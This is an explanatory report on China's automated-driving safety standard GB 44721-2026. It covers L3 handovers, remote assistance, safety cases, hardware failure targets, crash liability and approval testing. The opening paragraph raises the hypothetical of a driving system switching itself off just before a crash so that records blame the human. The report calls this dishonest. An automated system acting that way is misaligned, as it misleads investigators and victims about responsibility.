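差评 raises the suspicion that a system might switch itself off 0.1 seconds before a crash so that the record shows a human was driving. This would be dishonest, and the handover rules would also make it pointless, because a request 0.1 seconds before impact gives the driver no usable time and the ADS remains responsible for the driving until the person has taken over.

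Ji went further and told Yuan that the standard makes the manufacturer liable for accidents the car causes within its operating range, and the driver liable if they have not taken over after ten seconds. This is one academic's reading, and it fits poorly with a product standard. It also conflicts with the draft traffic law, which would hold the manufacturer responsible for violations even during a minimal risk manoeuvre, when the automated function is still active.

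### The driver who has stopped watching

The standard measures an L3 system against an attentive driver, but the person who takes over from the system may not be attentive. The monitoring detects sleep better than inattention. Someone watching a film on the central screen has open eyes and a raised head, so they may pass both checks without having looked at the road for half an hour. Ten seconds later, they are expected to judge the speed of a car in the mirror.

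If the person is slow to take over, the ADS must still meet the same benchmark until the handover is complete. But the trip also includes the minutes after the handover, so an L3 system can drive well during its own part and still make the whole trip more dangerous.

Suppose, with invented figures, that attentive drivers have 67 crashes per 100 million km on a motorway, and the ADS has 50 while it is driving. It issues an intervention request every 1,000 km, and one request in 4,000 ends in a crash shortly after the person takes over. That adds 25 crashes per 100 million km. The ADS has about a quarter fewer crashes than attentive drivers if only its own driving counts, but the trips as a whole have 75 crashes, about 12% more than attentive drivers have.

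A manufacturer could reply that the extra 25 crashes are the fault of people who promised to be ready. That is fair when someone ignores a clear warning or tapes over the camera. It is less convincing when many people struggle even though they use the car as its maker intended, because the ADS determines when to request a takeover. The condition on unreasonable risk applies here even if the driver benchmark does not. If the manufacturer could prevent most of these crashes by giving 20 seconds' notice before predictable exits, it would be hard to call them a reasonable risk.

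The company can also reduce how often the ADS hands over to the driver. Each additional kind of roadworks the ADS can handle removes some handovers, and slowing to a stop may be safer than handing over in the middle of a difficult merge. This is one reason to think the L3 rules will push manufacturers towards systems that need the driver less, though the rules also make L3 more expensive to build.

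### Remote assistance for L4

Robotaxi companies usually have control-room staff who can help a car that gets stuck. The June draft allows this help, but according to Internet Info Agency, it requires an L4 system to manage risk by itself, without relying on remote assistance for the dynamic driving task. 电子技术应用 lists remote assistance among the L4 topics in the final text, so the issued standard regulates it too.

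The February draft was more specific. Sidley reports that it allowed remote assistance in situations the system could not handle, such as collisions, malfunctions and passenger requests. It also required companies to monitor the communications link and manage the exchange of information with the assistants.

If a robotaxi stops behind a fallen tree, a remote assistant may look through its cameras and confirm that it can pass on the left. The car still has to watch for cyclists, choose its speed and brake if somebody steps out. If the assistant were steering, a break in the connection could leave nobody in control. Even with a working connection, a delay of 0.3 seconds means that a car at 50 km/h has moved about 4 m by the time the assistant sees the camera image.

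Some local rules give remote staff a larger role. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* lists a Chongqing law, in force since 1 November 2026, whose provisions include remote takeover by a safety officer through a cloud platform. Shanghai's measures for testing and demonstrations require one remote safety officer per car by default, or at least one for every three cars if the authorities agree. They also require someone to reach an immobilised driverless car within 15 minutes.

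These rules need not contradict the national standard. Chongqing can allow an officer to take control even though the standard requires the car to be safe if no officer does. The standard needs to be strict because one officer may be responsible for three cars. If two of them call at once, one must be able to wait safely in traffic. A company that relied on remote driving to handle busy junctions could perhaps run a supervised trial in Chongqing, but it would struggle to get the model approved under the standard.

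### Why L3 has more numbers than L4

The February draft set far more detailed requirements for L3 than for L4, the more advanced level, which Sidley found counterintuitive. Most of the draft's few numerical criteria applied to L3. There are good reasons for the difference, and they have little to do with which system is more dangerous.

L3 highway driving is a narrow task. Traffic moves in one direction, there are few pedestrians, and the stopping distance gives a sensible minimum for sensor range. An L4 robotaxi may go from a wide avenue to a market street in two minutes, and a forward range of 130 m is of little use when a delivery van blocks the view after 10 m. For L3, the drafters could also borrow from Regulation No. 157, and they had to set times for a handover that L4 does not have.

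A braking rate that suits other vehicles can be unsuitable for a bus. After a delay of 0.5 seconds, a bus at 40 km/h that brakes at 5 metres per second squared stops in about 18 m, but anyone standing in the aisle may fall. Braking at 2 metres per second squared to protect them would increase the stopping distance to about 36 m, so the bus would have to detect hazards twice as far ahead or drive more slowly. It would still have to brake hard for a child in its path, since a fall in the aisle is usually better than hitting a pedestrian. The maker of an L4 bus should check the L4 annex of the final text for the limit on acceleration with standing passengers and any exception for emergencies.

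The standard sets fewer numerical requirements for L4, so assessors have to rely more on the general benchmark. They must use it to judge how fast a robotaxi may pass a school and how long it should wait for an elderly person to cross. Reference driver models can help them assess sudden conflicts, but much of city driving consists of small decisions made when no crash is close. This gives officials more discretion over L4 and companies more freedom to find their own solutions.

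The L3 numbers do not replace the benchmark either. A car could detect a lorry at 130 m and still brake too late because its software takes four seconds to identify it. The car would meet the detection requirement but fail the benchmark, because a competent driver would have braked in time.

### Crossing a solid line

The June draft did not clearly permit a robotaxi to cross a solid centre line to get around a broken-down lorry on a two-lane road. It required an L4 system to be able to enter the next lane to get around an obstacle, but that ability would also be useful on roads with broken lines. Traffic law generally forbids crossing a solid line, and the February draft required the ADS to comply with traffic law.

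A competent driver would wait a moment, check that nothing was coming and drive slowly around the stopped lorry. If the robotaxi stayed behind the lorry, it could block the road for an hour, and impatient drivers behind it would overtake both vehicles with a worse view. A remote assistant could help by confirming that the lorry has broken down and is not just waiting at a red light, but the robotaxi would still do the driving.

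The draft traffic law gives a carmaker a reason to design the car to drive more cautiously than the competent driver would. The maker would be responsible for the violation if the car crossed the line, while waiting may not violate any rule. The planned tests of compliance with traffic rules could strengthen this incentive if they treated every crossing as a failure. Regulators should therefore specify when a car may cross, for example when the lane is blocked, the car has stopped first, and its sensors show that the other side is clear for long enough to get past.

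An emergency is a clearer case. Suppose a pallet falls off a lorry 50 m ahead of an L3 car travelling at 100 km/h, with a solid line between the car and an empty lane. If the car brakes at 8 m/s² after half a second, it still hits the pallet at about 50 km/h. To steer around the pallet instead, it would have to move 2 m sideways in the roughly 1.3 seconds left after the same delay. That takes an average sideways acceleration of about 2.4 m/s², which is sharp but possible on a dry road.

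The L3 rule in the February draft prohibited only unnecessary crossings of a lane boundary, and crossing to avoid the pallet is necessary. The duty to minimise overall risk also favours crossing if the next lane is empty. If a motorcycle is alongside, the car should stay in its lane and brake, because hitting the pallet at 50 km/h is likely to hurt the car's belted passengers less than a sideways collision would hurt the rider.

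## What manufacturers must prove and keep doing

To get an L3 or L4 model approved, a manufacturer must satisfy the authorities about both itself and the car. GB 44721-2026 requires it to run a safety management system, the set of roles and routines a company uses to find and control risks, and to write a safety case for the ADS. The standard requires both because a well-run company can still design a bad system, and careless software updates can make a good one dangerous.

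### The safety management system

The ministry's announcement names four parts of the safety management system: policy, risk management, assurance and improvement. Together they must cover design and development, production, and the time after deployment. In *自动驾驶首部强标落地* (葛 and 肖, 2026), Gu Gongyao, a vice president of the driving-software supplier Momenta, lists the same four parts and adds a heading for each of the three stages, making seven in total.

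If engineers find that low sun sometimes blinds a car's front camera, the policy determines who may stop the launch and whether an engineer can ask for that without risking their career. Under risk management, the engineers estimate how often the glare occurs and what harm it could do, then choose a remedy, such as a second sensor or a lower speed. Assurance means checking that the remedy works, for instance by counting how often cars on the road still fail to detect the vehicle ahead at sunset. If the count is higher than the engineers predicted, improvement means changing the car and finding out why the prediction was wrong.

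The guidance for the UN rules is more specific about the policy. According to UNECE, the approval authority should verify that the policy covers the company's safety principles and objectives, the risks inherent in ADS work, the organisation's structure, evidence of commitment, and ways of involving staff in a safety culture. A written policy doesn't show that a company follows it, so the best evidence of commitment is probably a decision that cost the company money, such as postponing a launch.

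In the February draft, as 葛 and 肖 describe it, the system also covers over-the-air software updates, incident handling after sale, and supply chain risks, and the authorities may check periodically that the company follows it. The supply chain matters because many carmakers buy their driving software but are still responsible for it. They therefore need contracts that give them the supplier's test results and advance notice of every change.

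Companies that took part in China's earlier trials will recognise much of this. The 2023 guide to those trials, *智能网联汽车准入和上路通行试点实施指南（试行）*, required a manufacturer to have a dedicated organisation for developing automated vehicles. It also required full-time teams for functional safety (faults in the electronics), safety of the intended function (designs that prove inadequate), cybersecurity and data security, and software updates. Newcomers can find international guidance on achieving and demonstrating safety at L3 and L4, including after deployment, in BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems*.

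### What goes into the safety case

The February draft devoted a 17-page annex to the safety case. 葛 and 肖 report that the file must first describe what the ADS does, including how it is configured and when it switches on and off. The company then describes the hardware and software components, what each does and how the ADS is connected to the rest of the car. It also identifies the risks and explains how it has reduced, mitigated or accepted each. Next, it summarizes the hazard analysis and gives the criteria it used to verify the system and the goals it had to reach.

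No system removes every risk, so an honest company will list some remaining risks that it has accepted. Its reasons for accepting them deserve an assessor's attention, because the company relies on them to argue that it meets the condition on unreasonable risk. Arguing that a remedy was expensive is weaker than arguing that it would have caused more crashes than it prevented.

*从“证明能开”到“证明安全”！首部L3/L4级自动驾驶强制性国标报批* (刘, 2026) reports that the June draft adds a requirement for companies to argue in the form of claim, argument and evidence. A claim is a statement about the system that could be false. The evidence is a set of facts, such as test results, and the argument explains why those facts support the claim. Without the argument, a company could submit ten million kilometres of test driving and leave the assessor to guess what they prove. Kilometres driven only in sunshine, for example, prove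 very little about how the system drives in rain.

### A worked example of a safety case

Take the claim "the system handles a cut-in at least as safely as a competent and attentive driver". A company that uses a reference driver model could divide it into five sub-claims:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Possible flaw |
|---|---|---|
| The tested cut-ins resemble those the car will meet | Recordings of Chinese traffic within the design operating conditions | Few recordings made at night or in rain |
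| The simulated human is competent and attentive | Data on how quickly attentive people react | The simulated human reacts too slowly |
| The ADS detects the other car in time | Detection delays measured on track and road | Tests only in good weather |
| The ADS avoids every collision that the simulated human avoids | Thousands of simulated cut-ins | The tested software is not the version on sale |
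| The simulation matches the real car | The same cut-ins on the track and in simulation | The comparison covers only gentle cut-ins |

The argument is that if all five sub-claims are true, the ADS will avoid any cut-in collision that a good driver would have avoided. But if the company is 95% sure of each sub-claim, and the doubts are independent, it can be only about 77% sure that all five are true. Even if all five are true, they don't fully support the claim, because "at least as safely" covers more than avoiding collisions. The company should add that the ADS does not hit harder than a good driver would when a crash is unavoidable, and does not brake so sharply for harmless drifting that the car behind runs into it.

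An assessor should challenge the third sub-claim first, because simulations often give the driving software the exact position of every other vehicle. This tests the software's decisions but not its ability to detect other vehicles, so the results can be excellent even if the real car detects them poorly.

In the earlier example of a car at 60 km/h and another cutting in at 40 km/h, the reaction-time driver needed a gap of 10.0 m. Suppose the ADS detects the other car after 0.2 seconds and starts braking 0.3 seconds later. With the same brakes, it needs only 6.4 m. If detection takes 0.9 seconds on a wet night, the ADS needs 10.3 m, slightly more than the driver. The claim fails whenever detection takes longer than 0.85 seconds, and an average detection delay of 0.3 seconds over all conditions would hide those cases.

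The assessor should therefore ask how often detection takes longer than 0.85 seconds in the worst conditions in which the manufacturer allows the system to drive. Even if the manufacturer runs 300 cut-ins on wet nights and the ADS detects every one in time, the true rate of late detection could be as high as 1%, because a system with that rate would pass all 300 about one time in twenty. At that rate, a fleet that meets 100,000 such cut-ins a year would detect about 1,000 of them late, though most of those would still leave enough room.

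According to 刘, the June draft requires companies to verify that their simulation results match tests of the real vehicle. This addresses the right weakness, but only if the comparison includes wet nights. Agreement with track tests on dry summer afternoons shows only that the simulation is accurate in those conditions.

### Ten dangerous failures per billion hours

Accounts of the standard mention a hardware target of at most 10 dangerous failures per billion hours of operation. The ministry's announcement does not include this target, so a manufacturer would need to check the final text for it. ISO 26262 sets the same limit for random hardware failures in its most demanding safety class. It applies the limit separately to each safety goal, such as "the car must not lose its brakes", so the total for a whole car may be higher.

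Engineers calculate the figure from the failure rates of individual parts and the chance that a backup takes over. Suppose the brakes have two power supplies, each of which fails 1,000 times per billion hours. If one fails, the car detects it at once and stops within 36 seconds, so the brakes lose all power only if the second supply fails in that time. This happens about 0.00002 times per billion hours. But if one failure in 200 disables both supplies together, perhaps because water gets into a shared connector, the rate from this fault alone is 10 per billion hours, which equals the entire allowed rate. The assessor should therefore check most carefully whatever the two supplies share.

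The target is strict enough that a million cars, each using the ADS for an hour a day, would together have about four dangerous hardware failures a year.

The hardware calculation does not cover poor decisions by software that is working as intended. If the ADS mistakes a white trailer for bright sky, but the camera delivered a good picture and the computer carried out every instruction correctly, that counts as zero hardware failures. A backup computer running the same program on the same picture will make the same mistake. If the software in those million cars makes one serious misjudgement every 100,000 hours, the fleet will have 3,650 of them a year, roughly a thousand for every dangerous hardware failure. A company that advertised the hardware figure as its system's overall safety would leave out nearly all of the danger.

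### Informing and training users

The manufacturer has to tell users the level of automation, what the system can and cannot do, how it controls the car and when their own role changes. The ministry's announcement mentions the company's website and the car's display as channels besides the manual. SESEC understands these extra channels as compulsory, but the Chinese verb is 可, "may", so the company seems free to choose where else to put the information.

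The standard also sets requirements for user training, and the draft traffic law would make such training a statutory duty. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, Article 102 would require manufacturers and importers to train owners and managers of automated vehicles, supply understandable manuals and videos, disclose the design operating conditions truthfully, and avoid advertising that is inconsistent with those conditions.

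The phrase "owners and managers" does not cover someone who borrows the car. In an L3 car, the borrower has to take over when the ADS issues an intervention request, but may never have heard one before. A manufacturer could address this by requiring each new driver to complete a short on-screen lesson before the ADS will switch on.

The announcement does not mention whether users have to confirm that they have understood. A company will want confirmation anyway in case of a dispute, but a ticked box under forty pages of text doesn't show that the user understood them. Correct answers to two questions would be better evidence, such as "May you sleep while the system is on?" and "What must you do when the seat shakes?"

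Manufacturers also face risks if their advertising is misleading. The Supreme People's Court's opinion of September 2026 provides remedies for people misled about a car's level of automation or its performance. Since 27 August, MIIT and three other authorities have been running a one-year campaign on vehicle quality, in which they check whether marketing matches what the product can do.

### Recording data

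A separate mandatory standard, GB 44497-2024, requires cars with an ADS to record data about automated driving. Its consultation draft had chapters on which data to record, how to store and read them, how to protect them from tampering, and how well the recorder survives a crash. An older standard, GB 39732-2020, covers event data recorders, which capture data about crashes.

An event data recorder can show that a car was doing 62 km/h and braked half a second before impact. The automated-driving record can show whether the ADS or a person was driving, and when the system issued an intervention request. To judge the ADS against a competent and attentive driver, an investigator also needs to know what the system detected and when. For example, braking half a second before hitting a child is poor performance if she was visible for three seconds, but very good if she was visible for 0.7 seconds.

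Companies also have a reason to keep more data than the minimum. In *自动驾驶汽车迎来安全新标尺* (俞 and 邱, 2026), Li Jun, a Tsinghua University professor who works on automated driving safety, says that investigators of a conventional crash look at the driver. He expects that after a crash involving an ADS, regulators, insurers and courts will look first at the company's algorithms, data and safety processes. A company that kept no record of what its car detected would have little evidence to show them.

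### Monitoring after sale

The safety case contains predictions that the manufacturer can check once the cars are on the road. The company in the cut-in example predicted that detection would rarely take longer than 0.85 seconds. Once 50,000 customers are driving the car through a wet autumn, the company can measure how often detection takes longer than that. If late detections are five times as common as predicted, the safety case is wrong even if nobody has crashed yet, and the company should correct both the car and the safety case.

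According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the UN regulation sets up a framework for monitoring and reporting after deployment. In China, the assurance duties in GB 44721-2026 also continue after deployment, but SESEC reports that MIIT is still preparing supporting rules on data logging and incident management. A manufacturer can therefore know that it must monitor its cars before it knows exactly which incidents it must report, to whom and how quickly.

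刘 reports that the June draft counts the ADS software, the perception system, the design operating conditions and the strategy for minimal risk manoeuvres among the features that determine whether two cars are of the same type. A company that fixes late detection with new software should therefore check whether the updated car is still of the type the authorities approved.

If a company does not act, the authorities could do so under Article 101 of the draft traffic law. They would organise risk assessments of automated-driving functions and could order a manufacturer or importer to suspend or stop the use of a dangerous system, or to recall the cars.

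Li named four problems that he thinks companies still have to solve, and the safety case depends on all four. Companies need a standard way to measure the continuing safety of cars in use, and a way to verify AI software's perception and decision-making. They also have to show that ordinary people would accept the remaining risk, and to deal with new dangers as they appear on the road. The national automotive standards committee has begun work on the second problem. On 10 November it published six drafts of non-binding guidance on AI in vehicles, two of which concern building and testing end-to-end systems.

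### What companies have said about cost and feasibility

Most of the companies that have commented publicly like the standard, and most of them expect to gain from it. Gu said that it makes the market harder to enter and better protects leading suppliers with full testing capabilities from competitors. Momenta, one such supplier, took part in discussions of the standard. According to figures reported by 刘, it holds 65% of the market among independent suppliers of city driver assistance in China. Its chief architect for global solutions, Rao Qing, told 刘 that stricter rules will drive out bad products and keep the good ones.

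Pony.ai, a robotaxi company, told 俞 and 邱 that the standard would direct resources to leading firms with complete testing systems and speed up its own robotaxi and truck business. Gu Jianmin, chief technology officer in China of Valeo, a parts supplier that sells sensors for automated cars, also expects the standard to weed out weaker firms. Xu Jun of the carmaker Leapmotor said only that Leapmotor will build products that meet any standard the state issues.

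These statements are better evidence about competition than about whether manufacturers can meet the standard. A market leader may welcome an expensive rule because its smaller rivals are less able to afford it. The companies most likely to struggle also did not speak to these reporters.

People with less at stake give a similar account of the costs. Cui Dongshu of the dealers' association expects higher spending on development, testing and compliance, with the most pressure on small and medium-sized carmakers that rely on bought-in systems, but no widespread price rises in the short term. Jiang Han, a researcher at the Pangoal Institution think tank, told 刘 that companies will spend more on backup systems, faster chips, safety cases and insurance, and that mass production will gradually spread the cost. Neither gave an amount in yuan. Savings from mass production are plausible for chips,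 which get cheaper in volume, but less so for safety cases, because every major change to the system requires new evidence however many cars the company sells.

### Who answers for a violation or a crash

On 21 November 2026, *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* still listed the revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law as a first-reading draft. Public comment closed on 26 September. Bills before the National People's Congress Standing Committee usually have three readings, so the revision's articles may still change.

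Article 97 of the draft makes the manufacturer or importer responsible for violations by an active ADS and places the burden of proof on the company. If a speed camera caught an L3 car at 140 km/h because the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator, the company would have to prove it. Without a good record, it would be held responsible for what its customer did.

Article 98 covers the investigation of crashes, not compensation for them. The police could obtain the car's data and other evidence, and would have to use qualified institutions for any technical examination. The manufacturer, the importer or whoever acts for them would have to cooperate.

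Article 11 of the Supreme People's Court's opinion of 7 September 2026 leaves compensation to existing law. If a vehicle defect caused the crash, the victim can claim from the producer or the seller. Courts that need data to establish the cause may also order manufacturers, sellers, operators and others who control it to hand over true and complete records. The opinion therefore does not support Ji Xuehong's statement to 袁 that the standard itself divides liability between carmaker and driver.

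Different parties can therefore be responsible for the traffic violation and the injury in the same incident. If an L3 car runs a red light with the ADS on and injures a cyclist who had a green light, the draft law would make the manufacturer responsible for the violation. For the injury, Article 76 of the present law makes the compulsory insurer pay first, up to its limit, and then the "motor vehicle side", which normally means the driver or owner. The cyclist could claim from the manufacturer instead, but would generally have to show that a defect in the car caused the crash.

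Under the opinion's specific rule for driver assistance, if a defect and a careless driver together cause harm, the victim can claim from both the driver and whoever is liable for the defect. Article 1172 of the Civil Code then makes each pay according to their share of responsibility, or equally if the shares are hard to determine. Article 1172 is general, so a court could also apply it to an L3 driver who ignored a takeover request that the system issued too late.

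### Whether compliance defeats a defect claim

Article 46 of China's Product Quality Law, as amended in 2018, defines a defect as an unreasonable danger to people or to other people's property. Where a national or industry standard protects health and safety, a defect means failing to comply with that standard.

A manufacturer will rely on the second half, arguing that its car had no defect because it complied with GB 44721-2026, a standard that exists to protect safety. Chinese lawyers have long disagreed about whether complying with a safety standard rules out a defect. One view is that a company needs to know what the law expects before it mass-produces a car. The opposing view is that a standard is a minimum, written before its drafters had seen the product, and a victim should not lose a claim because the drafters failed to foresee the danger.

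The argument that a compliant system is not defective is weaker than usual for GB 44721-2026, because the standard itself prohibits unreasonable risk. That is nearly the same test as the first half of the legal definition of a defect, so a victim who proves that the ADS posed an unreasonable danger has probably also proved that it did not comply. If the standard only required a forward detection range of 130 m, a car that could detect objects at 131 m would comply, and a victim who thought the range too short would have to argue against the standard. Type approval does not protect the company from a finding that the ADS did not comply. It shows that the authorities were satisfied with the evidence they saw, and a court may see evidence from three more years of driving.

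A better reply for the manufacturer is that one crash does not prove an unreasonable risk. An ADS with 50 crashes per 100 million km may be safer than any careful driver, even if each of the 50 victims can show a video of a collision that looks inexcusable. The court would have to ask whether the company could have removed the cause at a reasonable cost and without creating other dangers. The safety case may show whether it could have done so for late detection on wet nights. If the company listed that risk and accepted it because a better sensor cost 800 yuan, the victim's lawyer will want to cite that page in court.

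The victim's case is much simpler when the car breaches the standard. The car is then defective under the second half of the definition, and the victim only has to prove that the defect caused the crash. For example, a car without the required seat-belt monitoring is defective, but that defect did not cause a collision in which the driver was belted and awake.

Monitoring after sale also affects liability. Under Article 41 of the same law, a producer is not liable for a defect that science and technology could not have revealed when the product went on the market. But Article 1206 of the Civil Code requires a producer that discovers a defect later to act, for example by warning users or recalling the product, and makes it liable for the additional harm if it acts too late or does too little. A company that monitors its fleet closely will discover defects sooner, and then it can no longer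 claim it didn't know about them. Without a duty to monitor, its lawyers might therefore advise against monitoring.

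## How inspectors check the claim

Inspectors run three checks on a manufacturer's claim that its ADS matches the competent and attentive driver. They assess the company's safety management, review the safety case, and run confirmatory tests on the car. The ministry's announcement puts the tests last and says they build on the other two checks.

The announcement assigns the confirmatory tests to third-party testing bodies but does not specify who assesses the company and its safety case. MIIT grants the approval, so it is responsible for both assessments, even if outside experts read the documents on its behalf.

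Suppose a carmaker applies for approval of a saloon with an L3 motorway system that works at up to 100 km/h. The carmaker bought the driving software from a supplier. The saloon has a tow bar, and the system's design operating conditions do not exclude trailers.

### The company's safety management

According to the announcement, inspectors judge both the company's safety management and the safety case on qualities that include completeness (完整性) and robustness (鲁棒性). The announcement gives no scores and no list of faults that would lead to refusal. Completeness is fairly easy to judge because inspectors can see when, for example, a company has no procedure for handling incidents after sale. Robustness presumably means that the procedures still work under pressure, for example when the safety manager is on leave two weeks before a launch.

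The 2023 guide to China's earlier trials suggests what inspectors might ask to see. It required a written workflow for developing the ADS, including each department's duties and how the company reviews and verifies the work. The company also had to understand how the car's perception, decision and control systems connect, and how to diagnose their faults. This requirement would be the hardest to meet for a carmaker that buys its driving software. The company also had to keep a database of who made each of those systems and how well it performs.

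A good way to check whether a company follows its procedures is to trace one old problem through its records. Suppose test drivers reported last spring that the saloon braked for overhead signs. The records should show who received the report, what the supplier changed, and which tests the carmaker repeated before accepting the new software. If the carmaker installed the update without repeating any tests, it should fail, even if its procedures are complete on paper. The saloon's maker repeated the tests, so it passes.

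### The safety case

Op den Camp and de Gelder sort the requirements of UN Regulation No. 157 into specific, general and soft ones, each of which needs a different kind of evidence. The same division works for the Chinese drafts:

| Requirement | Example from the Chinese drafts | What the inspector examines |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | Detecting objects 130 m ahead at 120 km/h | Every test result, and how the company chose the tests |
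| General | Creating no unreasonable risk | An argument supported by figures |
| Soft | A reasonable strategy for areas the sensors cannot fully detect | A description of what the car does, test reports and spot checks |

Failure is clearest for specific requirements, because a car that first detects the object at 110 m has missed the required distance. A general requirement is not met when the argument for it has a gap. For soft requirements, an inspector may think the strategy is poor but be unable to prove it.

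The saloon's maker has run the official track tests, and the car passed every one. In the safety case, the maker claims that if the driver faints, the car can cross the slow lane and stop on the shoulder, and supports this with forty successful track runs. But an inspector who compares those runs with the design operating conditions notices that the car never had a trailer attached. A camping trailer would block the rear radar, so the car could not detect a lorry approaching in the slow lane. A competent driver towing the same trailer would fit wider mirrors and use them to check the lane.

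The track results are correct, but they support a narrower claim than the one in the file. The carmaker could either add sensors that see past the trailer, or exclude trailers from the design operating conditions and stop the ADS from switching on when something is plugged into the trailer socket. It chooses the exclusion, which is much cheaper, and adds a test to show that it works. If it had refused to do either, the safety case should have failed as incomplete.

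If the inspector had overlooked the tow bar, the testing laboratory might well have approved the car, since it would probably have tested the car without a trailer too.

### Track, road and simulation tests

The announcement names the three testing standards, but neither it nor the short entries in *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* give the scenarios or pass conditions. A manufacturer has to get those from the standards themselves. Some of the content is public, though. According to Sidley, the February draft called for tests with system failures, complex traffic and vulnerable road users. Sun Hang has also confirmed the electric bicycle scenario.

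The tests in this table are invented, but they show what each method is good at measuring:

| Method | Scenario | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Track (GB/T 41798) | A dummy lorry stands in the saloon's lane, and the saloon approaches at 100 km/h | The saloon stops or drives around it without contact in every run |
| Road (GB/T 44719) | Two hours on a busy motorway in the evening | The safety driver never has to prevent a collision, and the saloon breaks no traffic rule |
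| Simulation (GB/T 47025) | 5,000 cut-ins with different speeds and gaps | No collision in any case where braking at 6 metres per second squared would have prevented it |

Track tests measure how the real car, including its sensors and brakes, responds to a staged danger. Beijing's draft local standard *智能网联汽车封闭试验场地测试技术规范 第1部分：乘用车*, for example, includes test categories for traffic signals, obstacles, pedestrians, surrounding vehicles, emergency avoidance and takeover by a person. Its methods for testing at night and in special weather are in an informative (non-binding) appendix. The national standard may treat darkness differently, but a manufacturer should check before assuming that a pass on the track is evidence of how the car drives at night.

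Staging a scenario takes time, so laboratories can repeat each one only a few times. A car that fails one run in five would still pass three runs in a row about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). Results can also mislead if the dummy lorry reflects radar much more strongly than a real one, because the car will detect it too easily.

Road tests expose the car to unscripted traffic, such as a driver who hesitates at a slip road and then cuts across two lanes. They show whether the ADS copes with ordinary confusion, but serious dangers are rare, so two uneventful hours provide little evidence of how it handles emergencies. An amendment to the road-testing standard is out for public comment, with a proposed start date of 1 July 2027, the day GB 44721-2026 takes effect. A company that plans its road tests around the current version may have to revise them.

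Simulation can cover thousands of variations, including ones too dangerous to stage. MPR's *China Releases GB/T 47025-2026 for Automated Driving Simulation Testing* (2026), a note from a certification consultancy, lists Huawei, Baidu, Changan, Mercedes-Benz China and BMW China among the organisations that helped write the simulation testing standard. Their experience is useful, but these companies have an interest in tests that their own systems can pass.

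### Whether the simulator is credible

A pass in simulation is useful only if the real car would also have passed. *面向自动驾驶产品准入的仿真可信度评估体系* (张子晗, 吕斌斌 and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to assess this for type approval, consisting of management, analysis, verification and validation. Engineers usually use "verification" to mean checking that the program calculates correctly. For example, if a simulated car brakes at 5 metres per second squared from 100 km/h, it should stop in 77 m, the distance given by the formula. "Validation" means checking the program against reality, in this case by testing whether the actual car also needs 77 m.

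陈磊, 唐诚成 and colleagues (2025), engineers at the carmaker Changan, tried one form of validation in *自动驾驶仿真测试置信度评价方法研究*. They ran six tests of each of four types of scenario, which covered braking, accelerating and steering, and compared when the car acted and how its movements changed over time. The timing differed by less than 5%, and the movement curves had a correlation above 0.95, where 1 means that they rise and fall in perfect proportion.

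These are good results, but the two measures could miss an important error. Suppose the simulated car always brakes 25% harder than the real one. While both are braking, the curves are proportional, so the correlation is 1, and the timing is identical. But from 60 km/h, the real car needs 23.1 m to stop at 6 metres per second squared, while the simulated car needs 18.5 m. The real car would hit a pedestrian standing 20 m away, while the simulated car would stop in time. An inspector should therefore also ask for the difference in stopping distance, in metres.

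Somebody has to check each model in a simulator. ISO's guidelines on virtual test environments cover the environment as a whole and explicitly exclude the validation of individual models, such as sensor models. A simulator could therefore satisfy the guidelines even if its simulated camera detects objects in rain far better than the real one. Op den Camp and de Gelder would also require validation of the scenario database and the tools that select scenarios from it, because an accurate simulator is of little use if it runs only easy cases.

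The guidelines also cover open-loop tests, in which the software receives a recording that its actions cannot change. Such a test can show that the ADS noticed a cyclist and decided to brake, but not that the car would have stopped in time, because the recorded car does not respond to the software's decision. To check that, the laboratory needs a closed-loop test, in which braking changes what happens next.

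### Where the comparison with a human driver takes place

No test in the ministry's description compares the ADS with a human driver or a reference driver model. The manufacturer therefore has to make the comparison mainly in the safety case, where it argues that the ADS performs as well as a competent and attentive driver. Op den Camp and de Gelder say that quantifying what such a driver can prevent is an important research topic, so inspectors can't simply look up a figure.

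The tests still imply a benchmark driver, though nobody may have described one, because the distance at which a hazard appears determines how good a driver must be to pass. Suppose a dummy pedestrian steps in front of a car doing 50 km/h, and the car must stop by braking at 7 metres per second squared. If the dummy appears 25 m ahead, the car has to start braking within 0.8 seconds, which is faster than many attentive people could manage. If it appears 40 m ahead, the car has 1.9 seconds, and even a fairly drowsy driver could pass.

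A pass on the track therefore supports the claim about the human driver only if the testers can explain why they chose that distance. The drafters of the common test scenarios could publish the reaction time and braking a car needs to pass each one. Companies could then compare those numbers with those of the driver in their own safety case.

### The separate test of traffic rules

Article 96 of the draft Road Traffic Safety Law would require another test in addition to the confirmatory tests under GB 44721-2026. When a manufacturer applies to produce an automated-driving vehicle, or an importer applies to import one, a qualified inspection institution would have to test whether the vehicle obeys the traffic rules.

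The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the traffic police, is in charge of this test instead of MIIT. It organised the draft standard for the test, *智能网联汽车 道路通行规定符合性测试内容和方法*, and Article 103 would have it lead the writing of detailed rules. A carmaker could therefore satisfy MIIT's inspectors and still fail this test. For example, if the saloon misreads the hours on a sign and uses an empty bus lane at 7:30 in the morning, it breaks a traffic rule, even though it endangers nobody and a safety inspector might not object.

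The project began on 27 January 2026 with an 18-month deadline, and the draft standard would take effect a year after publication. If the drafters use all their time, it would take effect in the summer of 2028, about a year after GB 44721-2026. The law also has to pass. Meanwhile, companies can practise with *T/CTS 34-2025*, a voluntary standard from the China Road Traffic Safety Association (2025) for testing compliance with traffic rules in simulation, but passing it would not replace the official test.

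### How much discretion officials should have

Sidley mainly criticizes the February draft for being largely qualitative. The 62-page draft repeatedly uses words such as "appropriate" and "sufficient" without defining them. Because officials must approve a model before anyone can sell it, Sidley warns that this wording may give them considerable discretion.

In the case of the saloon, one inspector might reject the safety case because of the trailer, while another might accept a sentence in the manual telling owners not to use the ADS when towing. Both could cite the word "appropriate" to defend their decisions. A company that received the stricter decision could reasonably feel that the result had depended on which inspector it got.

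The UN rules face the same criticism, because they rely more on the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests. UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* does not defend that choice in detail, but Op den Camp and de Gelder do. They argue that no list of tests can include every situation an ADS may meet, because the number is "virtually infinite". The saloon passed every test on the list, and the inspector found the problem only because the safety case had to cover everything the car was allowed to do.

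Precise rules can also produce silly results. In May, the UN's experts discussed a proposal to include animals in the definition of other road users, and some asked whether an ADS would then have to respond to insects. A fully objective rule would need a minimum size for an animal, while a competent driver knows without one to brake for a cow and not for a moth.

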